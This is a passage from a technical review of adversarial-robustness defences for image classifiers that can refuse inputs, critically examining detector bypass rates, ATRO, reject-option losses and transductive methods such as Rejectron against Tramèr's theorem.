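- produces activations in the classifier that resemble those of clean images from the target class.

In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's system, a verifier learns to give altered images their original labels, so it is in effect an adversarially trained classifier. The system detects an attack when the verifier and the main classifier disagree. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and the verifier gets 86% on CIFAR-10 against the main classifier's 93%, but the system still uses the main classifier's labels.

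The table gives bypass rates in per cent. All the attacks targeted both the classifier and the detector. The last row gives the lowest bypass rate among four other detectors, each under a PGD attack on its own score.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity, 8/255 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
| Auto-PGD, l-infinity, 8/255 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 51.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner style, l2, 3.0 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 37.6 |
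| Best other detector, PGD, 8/255 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 99.7 |

The improvement under l-infinity attacks comes from the adaptive training. Without it, the bypass rate in one CIFAR-10 run rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures improved the verifier's clean accuracy but made detection slightly worse. A verifier trained without them had a bypass rate of 51.1% under PGD on CIFAR-10.

This result easily passes Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10, the formula gives 100 − (7 + 57 + 6) = 30% robust accuracy at 8/255, which implies a classifier with 30% at 4/255, where the best classifiers already had 79% in 2021. This makes the claim credible, but it also means that refusing images near the decision boundary of a good robust classifier could in principle protect far more images.

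Image size explains the apparent contradiction in the l2 results. On CIFAR-10, even the corners of the l-infinity ball used in training are only 1.74 from the original image in l2 distance, so an l2 budget of 3.0 reaches well beyond the training perturbations in every direction. SVHN images are the same size, and the bypass rate on them is nearly the same.

STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels. If the networks took them at that size, the corners of the region allowed in training were about 5.2 away. The system took 1.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.36 on CIFAR-10 for the same architecture, which suggests that the STL-10 inputs were larger. Spread evenly, a perturbation of 3.0 would then change each value by 4.6 brightness levels, compared with 13.8 on CIFAR-10 and the 8 that training allowed. The STL-10 test was therefore much milder, and its lower bypass rate doesn't show that the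 verifier resists l2 attacks better there. The CIFAR-10 test used six times the customary budget of ε = 0.5, so it provides little evidence about attacks at that budget.

### Training the classifier and the refusal together

In *ATRO*, a single training process produces both a classifier and a rejection function. For a two-class problem, let y be +1 or −1, let the sign of f(x) be the predicted class, and let the system refuse when r(x) is zero or less. Training minimises the highest value within the perturbation budget of

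max(1 + (α/2)(r − y·f), c(1 − βr), 0),

where c is the cost of a refusal and α and β are positive constants. The first term is large when the system accepts a wrong answer, and the second grows as it moves towards refusal.

The test that best isolates the effect of refusing used simple models on small datasets. On one dataset, with an l-infinity attack of size 0.01 and a refusal cost of 0.2, the error was 13.1% with joint training and 23.7% with adversarial training alone. When the attack was ten times as large, both methods had an error of 55.3%, and the jointly trained system never refused.

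The experiments with deep networks are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the task was to tell airplanes from everything else. After joint training with l-infinity perturbations of 4/255, the error was 8.9% under l2 attacks of size 80 and 12.4% at size 160. These sizes are apparently on the 0-to-255 scale, which makes them 0.31 and 0.63 on a 0-to-1 scale. If the test used the whole CIFAR-10 test set, only one image in ten showed an airplane, so a program that always answered "not an airplane" would have an error of 10% under any attack. The baseline could also refuse but had no adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show what refusing contributed.

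*Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024) analyses l2 attacks on a linear classifier that refuses when its score is within ρ of zero. If the weights have an l2 length of 1, a perturbation of length γ can shift the score by at most γ. With ρ = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, the attacker can't cause an error or a refusal if the score in favour of the true class is above 0.4. If that score is below −0.2, the attacker can get the classifier to give a wrong answer instead of refusing.

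Training such a classifier requires a smooth substitute for the true loss. Shah and colleagues argue that no differentiable convex function is suitable, because minimising it doesn't guarantee a minimal true loss. Their proof uses a condition that appears too strong, since it requires the classifier to answer whenever one class is even slightly more likely than the other. If the probabilities are 60% and 40% and the loss for refusing is 0.2, refusing is better, because answering has an average loss of 0.4 even without an attack.

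Their experiments, on artificial two-dimensional data, don't show a useful classifier either. With one of their losses and strong adversarial training, some classifiers refused every point, which gave an average cost of exactly 0.2. The classifiers that used the same loss and did answer were right on at most about half of the points they accepted, even without an attack.

### Refusing after seeing all the test inputs

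Tramèr's theorem assumes a fixed system that judges each image separately. Refusal can achieve more in transductive learning, where the system first sees all the test inputs together, without their labels.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow an attacker to submit any inputs, not just slightly altered ones. They explain why a defence then needs to be able both to refuse and to see the whole batch of inputs. A system that must always answer has no basis for labelling inputs unlike anything in its training data. A fixed system that can refuse will still accept some inputs it gets wrong, and an attacker who finds one can submit it 1,000 times. A system that sees the whole batch can detect 1,000 inputs in a region with almost no training examples.

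The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h, then looks for other classifiers that agree with h on the training data but often disagree with it on the test inputs. It refuses the test inputs on which they disagree with h. With n training examples and n test inputs, the share of test inputs it accepts and misclassifies plus the share of ordinary inputs it refuses is at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the chosen family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as much data.

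The guarantee doesn't limit how many of the attacker's inputs the system refuses, and in some cases the system should refuse most of them. The order of moves also matters. The attacker knows h and the algorithm but must choose the inputs before the system decides what to refuse, whereas in the white-box tests described so far, the attacker moves last.

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) returned to small perturbations and combined this setting with Tramèr's converse. The table shows what each theorem requires for a guarantee at budget ε. The result for test inputs without refusal comes from *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021).

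| What the system can do | A classifier must exist with no errors at | Data needed grows with d |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | ε | exponentially |
| Refuse | ε, not counting refusals of altered inputs | exponentially |
| See the test inputs | 2ε | linearly |
| Both | 2ε/3 | linearly |

These are amounts of data that suffice, so the exponential entries don't prove that such systems really need so much.

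The 2ε/3 comes from using a refusal radius of ε/3. When an attacker moves a clean image by ε, the learner needs a classifier that is right at the point one third of the way along and keeps the same label within ε/3 of that point. The altered image is 2ε/3 from that point, so the balls of radius ε/3 around the two points touch. If the system accepts the altered image, the label is also constant in the ball around it, and the two labels must agree because the balls share a point.

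The learner gets only the altered image, without the location of the one-third point, so it has to search for a classifier that works for every possible location. Such a classifier may not exist, in which case the method returns nothing. The guarantee therefore applies only when the search succeeds.

The practical version trains on the labelled images and on the test inputs, which it labels with the network's own predictions. It then refuses an image if PGD can change the predicted label within a quarter of the budget. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, under the strongest attack tried on each system.

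| System | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8% |
| Adversarial training with refusal | 63.4% |
| Best system that only sees the test inputs | 54.1% |
| Both | 73.9% |
| Rejectron's unsupervised variant | 14.5% |

The 73.9% accuracy isn't suspicious, because it is below the 79% limit that Tramèr's theorem implies given the best classifiers of 2021. Refusal contributed more to it than training on the test inputs did. Accuracy fell to 51.6% without refusal, but only to 72.5% when the test inputs were left out of training.

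The size of the benefit is less certain for a fixed network that the attacker knows completely. Another test in the same paper also used an adversarially trained network with refusal and the same attack loss, but gave 45.8% instead of 63.4%. At 45.8%, refusal would add only one point to plain adversarial training. The combined system trains its final network after the attack, using private randomness, so the attacker can only imitate the training and attack the resulting copies. This additional advantage probably explains part of the 73.9%.

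A detector that needs a batch of test inputs can't help a car that has to read a road sign immediately, but it can be of some use in a content filter. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running such a detector once a day and flagging its refusals for inspection, so that a platform could remove pictures it had already let through.
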